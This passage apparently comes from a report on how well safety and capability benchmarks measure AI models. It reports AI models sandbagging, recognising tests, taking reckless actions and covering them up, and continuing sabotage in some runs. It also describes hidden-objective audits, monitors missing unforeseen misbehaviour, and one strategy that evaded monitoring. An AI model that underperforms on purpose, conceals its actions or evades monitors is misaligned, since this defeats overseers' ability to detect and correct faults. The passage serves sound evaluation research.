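Physical scientists limit this kind of error by calibration, which means checking an instrument against a trusted reference and correcting its readings. A thermometer's readings are traceable if a series of such checks connects it to an agreed standard. In *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, Elija Perrier notes that this also works for the hardware that runs an AI model, since engineers can measure its power use in watts with calibrated instruments. But there is no agreed standard for harmlessness, and a benchmark's "true" answers often come from another AI model acting as grader.

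A difference between two scores is hard to interpret without a reference. Yu and colleagues give the example of a toxicity score that falls from 0.48 to 0.23. This roughly halves the score but may not halve users' exposure to harm. Perrier uses the standard distinction between ordinal scales, which only put things in order, and ratio scales, which have a true zero and so allow statements like "twice as much". Energy use is on a ratio scale, while leaderboard rank is ordinal. A refusal rate may not even be an ordinal measure of safety for users in crisis, since the model with the higher rate can be less safe.

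Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying a model's failure rate by how often the relevant requests occur in real use, as a partial remedy. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of self-harm prompts and 80.6% of prompts about violence and extremism. In WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, about 5 queries in 10,000 concerned self-harm and about 79 concerned violence and extremism. That gives roughly 11 failures per million queries for self-harm (0.022 × 0.0005) and 1,500 for violence and extremism (0.194 × 0.0079). The paper reports about 11,500 for violence and extremism, which does not follow from its own formula. The failure rates differ by a factor of about nine, but the recalculated failures per million queries differ by a factor of about 140. The weighted score reflects real use, but it still counts every refusal as a success.

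Researchers can also compare tests with one another. Desai and colleagues ran their 53 models on 56 benchmarks, grouped the benchmarks by what they are supposed to measure, and compared the resulting model rankings. They set aside eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or had formatting problems. Capability benchmarks with the same label mostly agreed. Benchmarks that shared the label "refusal", "safety detection" or "bias" often agreed weakly or not at all, and in some pairs the models that did better on one benchmark tended to do worse on the other.

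The bias benchmark BBQ appears to measure something other than bias. In a typical question, a model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information, and a model can miss it because of prejudice or poor reasoning. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy were closer to rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to rankings on other bias benchmarks. Yet BBQ is often the only bias result that developers report for a new commercial model.

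Across the benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared format for collecting and grading answers predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. Desai and colleagues caution that weak agreement does not prove a test is bad, because a word like "refusal" may cover several distinct behaviours. If it does, a developer should not present one refusal benchmark's result as the model's general tendency to refuse.

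### Can validation keep up with new models?

Collecting evidence of this kind takes time, and developers replace their models within months. Clinicians could spend a year rating conversations with a chatbot that its developer withdraws before they finish. Psychologists have worked on intelligence tests for over a century and are still trying to improve their validity. If developers had to validate every score fully before using it, they might have no usable results when they decided whether to release a model. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, describe the usual response, which is to build benchmarks quickly and expect them to be of little use within a few months.

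However, much of a validity argument concerns the test and the claim, so it carries over from one model to the next. Whether a bare refusal is an acceptable reply to a suicidal person does not depend on which chatbot gives it. A new model needs fresh checks for contamination and for changes in how it handles the tasks, but the developer does not have to start again. The comparison by Desai and colleagues gave similar results for the 27 models released before October 2024 and the 26 released after it. It took about 1,050 hours of computing on Nvidia H200 chips, or about a day on 44 chips. Desai and colleagues also published their data, so someone designing a new benchmark could run it on some of the same models with a modest amount of computing. Expert ratings and studies of real users would take longer.

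Salaudeen and colleagues also propose that developers make narrower claims while the evidence is thin and extend them as more comes in. Weidinger and colleagues add that other fields improved their instruments while using them. Early thermometers gave inconsistent readings, and scientists learned more about temperature by working to make them agree. Drug regulators require tests before approval and collect reports of harm afterwards. In the United States, such reports helped reveal that COVID-19 vaccines could cause myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, and led to a warning and a revised dosage recommendation for males aged 12 to 17. An AI developer could similarly compare test results with what happens after release. For example, if users often misunderstood code that worked correctly, the developer could start testing whether the code was easy to read.

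This is a good answer for harms that are fairly common and limited in scale, because developers can observe them and correct the test. It is much weaker for a rare catastrophe such as an attack with a biological weapon. Nobody can wait for several such attacks to calibrate a test, so claims about that risk have to rely on expert argument and on proxies such as laboratory trials.

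## The view that tests alone cannot show a model is safe

Sceptics agree that developers should state the assumptions behind a safety claim, but they doubt that anyone can yet defend some of those assumptions for the most serious risks. They think this would require a theory of how the model works and why it behaves as it does, which more test results cannot replace.

Most safety tests are black-box tests, in which the evaluator sends inputs and reads outputs without looking inside the model. Two deliberately unrealistic thought experiments show how little these tests can establish on their own.

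In the first case, a model correctly answers every question in a test of knowledge useful for making biological weapons. The model is only a look-up table that pairs each test question with a stored answer. It could not answer any other question, so it has no dangerous ability.

In the second case, a model fails the same test. One part of it detects questions from the test and sends them to a weak sub-model. Other questions go to the full model, which is an expert. The evaluator sees only poor answers and concludes the model is harmless. A test of behaviour could mislead in the same way if the sub-model behaved well and the full model did not.

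Most people reject both stories because they know something about how developers build models, so they are relying on that knowledge as well as on the test. Citing language models' record of coping with unfamiliar inputs only adds more test results. A model that learned from one set of data and does well on a second may still fail on a third.

Taken this far, the argument applies to any inference from experience. No number of lorries crossing a bridge proves that it will hold the next one. But engineers can infer from a theory of loads and materials that a bridge that holds 60 tonnes will also hold 20, and a bridge can't detect that it is being tested. AI evaluators have no comparable theory, and current models sometimes detect tests. The look-up table is an extreme case of contamination, which evaluators can often expose by writing new questions. New questions don't help with the second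 model if it detects that they are tests too.

### What a negative result takes for granted

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute turned this general worry into a list of assumptions. On their account, evaluators think of ways a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks for them, and try to get the model to do the tasks. If it can't, the developer infers that it is unlikely to be dangerous. That inference needs three assumptions, which are easier to defend when the danger is a person misusing the model than when it is the model acting on its own.

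| Assumption | Misuse by people | A model acting on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators have considered every route to harm | Possibly defensible, though harder if the attacker is a well-funded state | Much harder, because the model may notice routes that people miss |
| A model that fails the proxy task cannot do the dangerous one | Possibly defensible, with expert knowledge of the field | Unclear, because the model may succeed by a method no human would use |
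| Evaluators have drawn out the model's full ability | Possibly defensible, if they have more access than attackers will | Unclear, because they must get close to the model's true limit |

The assumption about proxy tasks holds only if a model must be able to do the proxy task in order to do the real one. Suppose the proxy is to write software that exploits a flaw in a server. A model that can't do this might still get into a company's network by persuading an employee to reveal a password.

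Developers also use tests to decide whether to keep training, which requires a claim about models that do not exist yet. They look for precursor abilities, which they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart list seven assumptions behind this approach. Evaluators must foresee the threats that the next models will pose, choose proxies that measure the precursors, and elicit the precursors fully. The precursors must be necessary for the dangerous ability. The gap in computing power between the precursors and the dangerous ability must be wide enough for evaluators to run a test within it. Evaluators must track everything that improves models, including data and training methods, and their forecasts must be accurate.

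If a developer tests after each doubling of training compute, and a model can go from a precursor ability to the dangerous one in less than one doubling, the warning may come too late. Barnett and Thiergart think that nobody can currently predict the size of the gap between the two abilities, or even show that there is one. They are more hopeful about tracking what goes into new models, provided that developers report it honestly.

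Barnett and Thiergart still want developers to run the tests, but they propose that regulators also require developers to publish and justify their assumptions, have outside experts review the justifications, and stop development if the justifications are inadequate. For high-risk systems, the assumptions would have to hold "with very high probability". Barnett and Thiergart also believe that nobody knows how to justify the assumption that tests have fully elicited an autonomous model's capabilities, so their rule could halt work on the most capable autonomous models almost immediately. Anyone who thinks a halt would have serious downsides will want a lower standard of proof, so part of this dispute is about the downsides of a halt rather than the quality of the tests.

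### Showing an ability and showing its absence

A single genuine success shows that a model can do something, but to show that it cannot, an evaluator has to rule out every prompt, tool and budget that might have produced a success. In its system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI accordingly calls its capability evaluations "a lower bound for potential capabilities".

Safeguards have the same asymmetry, since one working attack shows that they can fail. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours of computing on an Nvidia A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. Its best attack at first succeeded on 10% of tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark, and on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. Yet AISI's testers found universal jailbreaks in every round of their testing, often within hours. They had help that real attackers lack, including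 live feedback from the safeguards, and OpenAI worked to block the jailbreaks they reported. AISI still expected further testing to find similar ones. The 0% was the success rate of one attack, not an estimate of how often attacks in general would succeed.

### The arithmetic of a clean result

Suppose a model completes n independent test runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

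(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 300 clean runs, an evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%, and after 3,000, that it is below about 0.1%. At a rate of 0.1%, an agent doing a million tasks a day could still fail 1,000 times daily. Lowering the bound to one failure in a million would take about three million clean runs.

The 3/n bound assumes that the runs are independent, that they resemble real use, and that the grader would notice a failure. If 3,000 runs consist of 30 scenarios with 100 rewordings of each, and the fault depends on the scenario, n is effectively closer to 30 and the bound is closer to 10%. If the grader notices only half of all failures, the bound doubles to 6/n. If the tests never include the situation that triggers the fault, the calculation gives no information about it.

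Evaluators can also ask how far a clean assessment should change their opinion of the model as a whole. This is a job for Bayes' rule, which also gave the regulator's chances in the earlier example of a flawed test. Suppose the model has a 5% chance of a hidden dangerous fault before the assessment, and that the assessment wrongly flags 10% of sound models. If d is the detection rate, the probability that the assessment finds a fault that is present, then:

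P(fault | clean result) = 0.05(1 − d) / [0.05(1 − d) + 0.95 × 0.9]

| Detection rate | Chance of a fault after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 2.8% |
| 10% | 5.0% |

In the last row, the assessment flags faulty and sound models equally often, so a pass doesn't change the estimated risk. A developer could publish the same clean report in all three cases. Without some idea of the detection rate, a reader can't tell whether the report should lower their estimate of the risk by almost nine-tenths or not at all.

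### How often auditors find planted faults

Researchers can estimate the detection rate by deliberately giving a model a fault and checking whether auditors find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and gave it to four teams who did not know the objective or how the model had learned it. Three teams found the objective, using methods that included studying the model's internals, trying to provoke revealing behaviour, and searching its training data.

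Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes several later trials. It assesses the risk that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected customers in April 2026, might act harmfully of its own accord.

| Faulty models | Auditors | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 with instructions to show one of ten odd behaviours | An automated auditor alone | Found 7 of 10 |
| Four versions of Claude Sonnet 4 with subtle misalignment from realistic training | An automated audit and a brief human review | Found serious problems in all 4, and milder ones in the 4 ordinary versions used for comparison |
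| Three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with training to undermine Anthropic | A person working with an automated auditor | Found 3 of 3, and flagged neither of 2 harmless versions |
| One model with training to put flaws into code, but only in particular circumstances | Anthropic's alignment audit | Missed it |

These samples are small, so seven successes in ten are compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%, and three in three with a rate as low as 37% (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). Most of the faults were also easier to find than a determined model might make them. Anthropic says it tried extensively to hide the fault in only one of its major exercises, the one with four teams. The three Sonnet 4.5 versions were not explicitly trained to conceal what they were doing.

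In the trial where the audit failed, the model misbehaved only in circumstances the auditors did not recreate. Anthropic considers this consistent with its stated view that an audit may miss behaviour that is rare or absent in tests and early use. It adds that such a fault would do no harm in its current internal work, where those circumstances do not arise, but that a new tool or harness could change this. Anthropic's routine monitoring did catch the behaviour, and its checks on training data flagged the data that produced it.

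Early versions of Mythos Preview also gave evaluators a chance to find faults that nobody had planted. These versions sometimes took reckless measures to finish a difficult task and, in rare cases, seemed to cover them up. Before allowing staff to use the model as an agent, Anthropic tested its alignment for 24 hours, with about a dozen lines of investigation running in parallel. According to *Section 4a*, a published summary of part of the model's system card, these tests missed the most concerning behaviours, which became apparent only during monitored internal use.

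An auditor's detection rate also depends on the kind of fault. OpenAI measured this for the AI monitor that reads transcripts of its coding agents and rates any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. On 21 real transcripts that people had rated 3, the monitor gave a rating of at least 3 in 97.6% of its readings. OpenAI then removed each known category of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions in turn, to imitate a kind that nobody had foreseen. The monitor then rated fewer than half of the serious cases 3 or higher, although it still gave 95% of them at least a 2. Human reviewers mostly looked at transcripts rated 3 or 4, so they could have missed many of these cases. OpenAI said it was adding stages to pick out unusual cases with lower ratings. A safety claim about hidden faults needs the detection rate for unforeseen faults, which is probably lower than the rate for familiar ones.

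### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can lower the detection rate further. A faulty model may behave well only because it recognises the test, and auditors then cannot distinguish it from a sound model, which would behave well anyway.

If a model can recognise tests, the chance that auditors miss a fault depends on which tests it recognises. Suppose a faulty model would misbehave in 2% of runs but behaves well whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises a random half of 300 runs, the auditors still have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). If it recognises every scenario in which it would otherwise misbehave, they will see none, however many runs they add.

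Apollo Research's sandbagging test of GPT-5.5 is closer to the second case. The model showed signs of suspicion in 52% of the samples that gave it a reason to underperform and in none of the control samples. Some of its reasoning explicitly mentioned a test for sandbagging or deception. Across all of Apollo's tests, OpenAI reports a rate of 22.1%, compared with 17.3% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.4 and 11.7% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.3 Codex.

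Later figures do not continue this trend neatly. Apollo found written signs of awareness in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, against 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The 43% does not match the earlier 22.1%, so Apollo may have used a different version, set of tests or measure. Comparisons between models are therefore safer within a single system card. OpenAI warns that the 16% figure could mean either that Sol recognises fewer tests or that evaluators are less able to see when it does. In one sandbagging test, Sol was completely wrong about the test's purpose in about 70% of samples.

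AISI tested whether Sol would sabotage AI safety research and found no confirmed case when the model started with no sabotage under way. When AISI placed it partway through an act of sabotage, it actively continued in about 1% of runs. Sol showed awareness of being tested in 3.2% of runs in the first test and 9% in the second. AISI thought even these low rates limited how far its results apply to real use.

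Anthropic reported in Claude Sonnet 5's system card that the model expressed suspicions of being tested significantly more often than earlier models. In Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic found significant awareness of being tested that the model did not always express. Counting written suspicions may therefore miss much of this awareness.

There is some evidence that models sandbag. GPT-5.5 was the first OpenAI model to show no sandbagging on any test in one set run by Apollo, which implies that earlier ones had shown some. Anthropic found a transcript in which Mythos Preview had several unfairly good solutions to an AI research task and submitted a lower-scoring one to look less suspicious. This one transcript shows that a model can lower its own score on purpose, but not how often models do so.

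This creates a difficulty for Anthropic's case that it would have noticed dangerous hidden goals. The case depends partly on tests in which Mythos Preview was poor at concealment. In one test, the model had to complete a secret side task, and it escaped detection only about 3.8% of the time in transcripts with long reasoning. But a model with hidden goals would have a reason to do badly on these tests. Anthropic thinks it unlikely that the model did badly on purpose, because scores have risen plausibly from one generation to the next and the model would struggle to fake such a trend without leaving signs in its reasoning. However, Anthropic was surprised that Claude Opus 4.6, an older and generally weaker model, did better on two of its concealment tests.

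### Low priors, varied evidence and model internals

Developers can reasonably reply that they don't rely on tests alone. Anthropic first argues that Mythos Preview was unlikely to have dangerous hidden goals, even before considering its test results. Its earlier models lacked the skill to hide such goals reliably during heavy use, and no warning signs appeared, so its training process probably tends to produce models without them. Anthropic's researchers also tried to create misaligned models and found that small changes to normal training did not readily produce subtle or coherent misalignment.

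A low prior can make up for a low detection rate. With a prior of 1% and a detection rate of 50%, a clean result leaves a 0.6% chance of a fault, the same as with a prior of 5% and a detection rate of 90%. However, Anthropic gave the argument from earlier models less weight than before, because Mythos Preview was a bigger advance on its predecessor than previous models had been. Anthropic's experiments on creating misalignment also used a much weaker model. And a prior based on what training tends to produce is a rough theory of the system, so anyone who gives this reply accepts the sceptics' main point.

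The second reply is that one kind of evidence can reveal faults that another misses. Suppose an audit and a monitoring system each detect half of all faults and wrongly flag 10% of sound models. If their errors are independent, clean results from both reduce a 5% risk of a fault to about 1.6%. If they miss exactly the same faults, the second check adds almost nothing and the risk stays near 2.8%.

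Anthropic's monitoring caught a planted fault that its audit missed, which is evidence that the two methods are somewhat independent. Data from real work also help with evaluation awareness, because they record how the model behaves in use, whatever it believes about being tested. Anthropic treats such data as its main protection against that problem, but accepts that ordinary work contains fewer extreme or hostile situations than an audit.

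Other evidence suggests that the checks may share blind spots. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that many of Anthropic's AI evaluators belong to the same family as the model they assess, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Anthropic's researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts from key checks on Mythos Preview and found few important misses. But a METR employee who spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring devised one strategy that the monitors almost never caught. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that AI agents that take over alignment research could produce a badly misleading overall safety assessment even if none of them was trying to sabotage the work.

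Studying model internals comes closest to what sceptics ask for. Anthropic suppressed the internal activity that it associates with Mythos Preview recognising a test, then repeated many of its behavioural tests. The model became modestly more willing to go along with misuse and harmful instructions, but deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. This is reassuring if Anthropic suppressed the right activity. However, Anthropic has no direct evidence that the method would reliably expose a model that misbehaves only when it believes a situation is real, and it did not use the method in its most realistic audits.

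Together these replies make a catastrophic hidden fault in Mythos Preview look unlikely, but they do not show how unlikely, because nobody has measured the prior probability of such a fault, the detection rate for unforeseen faults, or the overlap between checks. Developers concede much of this. Anthropic judged the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), on the company's flagship model of September 2026, states that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. The replies will also weaken as models improve, because one of them depends on the model being too clumsy to hide its goals.

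### What would settle the matter

Larger blind trials would replace some of these guesses with measurements. If auditors found all 29 planted faults, they could claim a detection rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). The trials would need to use models as capable as those being released, kinds of fault new to the auditors, and the time and access of a real assessment. They should also include sound models, so that auditors could not succeed by flagging everything. Someone outside the audit team would have to choose the faults.

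Planted faults may still differ from those that arise in training. Developers could check this by recording what each audit found before release and comparing it with the problems discovered later. Anthropic's 24-hour assessment would count as a miss in such a record. Over several generations of models, the record would show how well audits find faults that are eventually discovered, but it would omit any that stayed hidden.

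To meet the sceptics' objection fully, researchers would need to predict misbehaviour from a model's internals before anyone had seen it. In a trial, they could examine a mixture of sound and faulty models and predict which would misbehave, and in what circumstances. If they were repeatedly right about unfamiliar kinds of fault, finding no sign of a fault in a new model would be good evidence that it had none. If they kept missing new kinds, a developer could not compensate by running more tests that the model passed.

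## Whether a score describes the model or the model with its harness and budget

Anyone who claims that a model lacks an ability is assuming that the evaluators drew out its best performance, which depends heavily on the harness and budget they chose. Every language model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can take in at once, and a long hacking or programming task soon produces more text than fits. The model may then lose a password that it found an hour earlier, or the run may stop. A harness can prevent this through compaction, in which the model summarises its earlier work and the summary replaces the original text. A harness may also end a run at the first wrong answer, or it may pass the error message back so that the model can correct its mistake. The model can test a program before submitting it only if it has a tool for running code.

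These features don't change the model, but each can change which tasks it completes. A model can therefore have a different score for each combination of harness and budget, and a published score applies to only one combination.

### How much the harness matters

GPT-5.5 did better with compaction on OpenAI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. OpenAI concluded that a harness without compaction would underestimate some models.

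SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems from real Python projects. The model edits a project's code, and automatic tests check whether the fix works. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that switching the harness changed the score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* gives these differences in percentage points. Epoch AI also tried different prompts and settings with gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond, where a model only answers multiple-choice questions. The scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that could be due to chance because the test has only 198 questions.

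Evaluators also improve their harnesses over time. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* records a major upgrade of the harness, test environments and token limits in February 2026, after which scores rose significantly. Epoch AI changed all three at once, so nobody can tell how much of the rise came from the harness. It retested key models and removed older results from its default chart. Otherwise, readers comparing older models' scores from before the upgrade with newer models' scores from after it would have credited the newer models with gains that came from the upgrade.

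The choice of harness can decide a safety verdict. Suppose a developer sets a danger threshold of 80%, and its model scores 70% with a standard harness and 85% with one that uses the developer's own context-management features. The 70% can be compared with other models' scores on the standard harness, but the 85% is a better guide to what a customer with those features could achieve.

### How much the budget matters

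In AISI's tests on cyber ranges, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at 100 million. If this is a relative gain, as seems likely, a model that completed 10 steps of an attack with the smaller budget could complete about 16 with the larger one.

AISI researchers McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) then checked whether the same thing happens outside cybersecurity, in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. They used one simple harness with compaction and allowed between 5 million and 30 million tokens per run, 10 to 1,000 times the usual limits. A model could submit up to 999 answers. In half the runs it received feedback on whether each answer was right, and in the other half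 it received only confirmation that the answer had been saved. Each model attempted each task five times under each condition. The researchers also reanalysed AISI's earlier cyber tests, which brought the total to 12 models and seven benchmarks.

The table combines their results with figures from AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this and related work.

| Test | Budget | Effect |
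|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-Bench Pro (software) | From 1 to 10 million tokens | About 25% better |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | From 1 to 5 million tokens | About 22% better |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | Over 10 million tokens | About 8% of tasks solved only at this level |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | Up to 10 million tokens | No gain beyond the usual budget |

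AISI thinks a larger budget helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying an exploit. The model gets little feedback of this kind in a medical conversation.

Long tasks also need more tokens. For each of 289 hacking and software tasks, AISI compared the successful run that used the fewest tokens with the time a skilled person would need. An agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work, and billions for a week's work. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. One of AISI's cyber ranges, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. In AISI's later tests, a version of Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. An evaluator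 who stopped at 10 million tokens might have concluded that neither model could complete it.

A small budget can also hide progress, because newer models usually gain more from extra tokens. AISI tracked the length of hacking tasks that models can complete. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. However, newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks.

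### When a score is a lower bound

McFadyen and colleagues plot the share of tasks that a model has solved by each point in its token budget. This share cannot fall as the budget grows, because a solved task stays solved. If it is still rising when the evaluator stops the run, the model would probably have solved more tasks with more tokens. The final score is then a lower bound on what the model can do, and a developer cannot use it to argue that the model's ability is below a danger threshold.

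If the curve has flattened, the evaluator may have found a ceiling for that way of using the budget, such as repeating runs, but not necessarily for others, such as letting each run continue for longer. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that over 32 runs of GPT-5 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, the share of problems solved at least once levelled off below 50%. McFadyen and colleagues found that scores on FrontierMath kept rising well past the usual budget when each run could continue for longer, but they used only 12 of its problems, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

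*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) measured four agent systems on four benchmarks at budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. It used Elo ratings, a scale from chess on which a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The best of ten independent attempts beats one further attempt with exactly those odds, so making ten times as many attempts adds 400 points. At small budgets, several systems gained more than 400 points from a tenfold increase within one session. At the largest budgets, all of them gained less, on average across the benchmarks. When the gains from longer sessions are shrinking, an evaluator may therefore get more from fresh attempts, provided they can pick out the best result.

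Evaluators can easily underestimate how long scores will keep rising with more attempts. The team behind RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, thought that the models of the time would soon plateau. According to joelbkr, in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, the team collected more data and scores kept rising.

A lower bound also has to come from genuine successes in realistic conditions. Telling a model when it has succeeded is reasonable in many hacking tests, because an attacker trying passwords finds out immediately whether one works. But a person following a chatbot's instructions for growing a pathogen doesn't get such reliable feedback. If evaluators let a model submit hundreds of answers to biology questions and told it when one was right, the score could exaggerate how much the model would help that person.

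### What a success costs

The expected cost per success, which OpenAI suggests reporting, can be compared with what a human expert would charge. Suppose that a model breaks into a certain kind of network in 5% of runs, and that each run costs $200. If p is the chance of success and c the cost of a run, an attacker needs 1/p runs on average, so:

expected cost per success = c/p = $200/0.05 = $4,000

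An expert who needed 20 hours and charged $200 an hour would also cost $4,000. METR (2026) notes that any comparison of what agents and people spend needs a common unit, such as dollars.

An attacker may need many more or fewer runs than the average. After 20 runs, costing $4,000, the attacker has a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64). A 95% chance would take 59 runs and $11,800. These figures assume that every run has the same 5% chance of success. They would not apply if the model always broke into one network in twenty and never into the others. In a real network, failed attempts may also alert the defenders.

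The cost per success depends on the budget for each run. AISI and the security company Irregular found that it first falls and then rises as the budget increases. With a very small budget almost every run fails. With a very large one, much of the money goes on runs in which the model has already made a fatal mistake. The following invented figures have this shape:

| Cost of a run | Success rate | Expected cost per success |
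|---|---|---|
| $50 | 0.5% | $10,000 |
| $200 | 5% | $4,000 |
| $600 | 20% | $3,000 |
| $2,000 | 25% | $8,000 |

An evaluator who tested only at $50 would estimate the cost of an attack at more than three times what an attacker needs to spend. Of the four budgets, $2,000 is the best for measuring what the model can do because it gives the highest success rate, but a sensible attacker would choose $600. Token prices also change, and if they fell by 90%, the $3,000 attack would cost $300 even if the model had not improved.

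### Does a harness make a model behave less safely?

Besides affecting what a model can do, the harness may affect whether the model is truthful, biased or too willing to agree with its user. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested this with six models, four ways of running them and four benchmarks, scoring 60,112 responses. Gringras preregistered the main hypotheses and analysis, and lists later changes to them.

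In the first condition, the model answered directly. In the second, it worked in a ReAct loop with a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad. The third added a critic, the same model instructed to look for unsafe, biased or false statements, and the model could then revise its answer once. In the fourth, map-reduce, the model split the question into parts, separate calls answered each part without seeing the original question, and a final call combined the answers.

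The benchmarks were BBQ for bias, TruthfulQA for common misconceptions, a set of opinion questions for sycophancy (agreeing with the user to please them), and a combination of XSTest and OR-Bench for refusing the right requests. Across all of them, models answering directly gave the response Gringras counted as safe 75.9% of the time. The rate was 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% with map-reduce. The drops with ReAct and the critic are within the two-point margin he had decided in advance to treat as negligible. The 7.3-point drop with map-reduce (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1) amounts to one extra unsafe response in every 14.

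These averages combine models with very different results. The table gives each model's safe-response rate and the change in percentage points with each harness. Gemini's figures omit the sycophancy test, on which the other models did badly, so its higher rate is not comparable with theirs.

| Model | Direct | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
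| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |

The direction of the change in measured safety also differed across benchmarks. With map-reduce, the average score fell by 19.3 points on TruthfulQA and rose by 8.4 on the refusal test. The average on sycophancy barely changed because large changes in individual models cancelled out. Opus 4.6 resisted the user's opinion in 49.0% of cases when answering directly and 32.2% with map-reduce, whereas Llama 4 went from 11.0% to 29.8%.

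Much of the drop in scores with map-reduce seems to come from the test format. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and when the model split up a question, it usually left out the answer options. Putting the options back for 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA, Gringras recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four models, but none of it for Llama 4. In a separate experiment, he gave five models the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. Open-ended answers scored 4.8 points higher on BBQ, 5.7 higher on TruthfulQA and 19.6 higher on sycophancy. GPT-5.2 was the least sycophantic model in the multiple-choice version, and Opus 4.6 was the least sycophantic in the open-ended one. Some of these differences may come from the marking, because a program marked the multiple-choice answers and an AI model marked the open-ended ones.

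The wording of a harness's instructions also affected scores. When Gringras strongly instructed models to check for bias, accuracy on BBQ fell in all six models, by 2.3 to 22.0 points. They became more likely to answer that a question could not be determined, even when the passage contained the answer. Strong instructions to check for misconceptions raised accuracy on TruthfulQA in all six. A mild version of the bias check used the same number of calls but changed BBQ accuracy by less than 4 points, so the extra calls did not cause the drop in accuracy.

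Harness choice explained only 0.5% of the variation in results, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. The harness can still matter to someone deploying Opus 4.6 with map-reduce, because opposite changes in other models reduce the overall figure. Gringras also estimated how reliably a single combined score would describe a model's safety. The estimate was 0.251 on a scale from 0 to 1, with an interval from 0 to 0.879, and Gringras argues that developers should not base release decisions on such a score. The interval is so wide that the score's reliability remains largely unknown, but a developer who wants to rely on one would need better evidence.

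The experiment has other limits. The harnesses were much simpler than commercial ones, and models used a tool in only about a quarter of the ReAct runs. Gringras built the testing software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, although map-reduce still lowered the average by 5.6 points when he excluded that model. BBQ may measure reasoning more than bias, as Desai and colleagues found, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean a model is more prejudiced. Gringras did not test deception or dangerous abilities. The study is good evidence that a safety score from direct questions may not carry over to another setup, but weaker evidence that harnesses make models more harmful.

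### A fixed harness or the strongest one

The developers of SWE-bench run every model in the same minimal agent to compare the models directly. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) does the same with OpenCode, an existing coding harness, and gives each model 10 hours, one graphics processor and 5 million tokens. Because some tokens cost more than others, an output token counts as two ordinary input tokens, and an input token the system has already stored counts as a tenth of one. Other researchers can repeat such a test, and no developer gets an advantage by tuning a harness to the tasks. Epoch AI warns that customising a harness for each model risks giving developers this advantage.

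But a shared harness can suit one model better than another. A model that works well with compaction loses more than its rivals when the harness lacks it. Epoch AI reduces this problem by offering both Anthropic-style and OpenAI-style editing tools. A small shared budget can also narrow the gap between a new model and an old one, so McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing them at matched budgets over a wide range.

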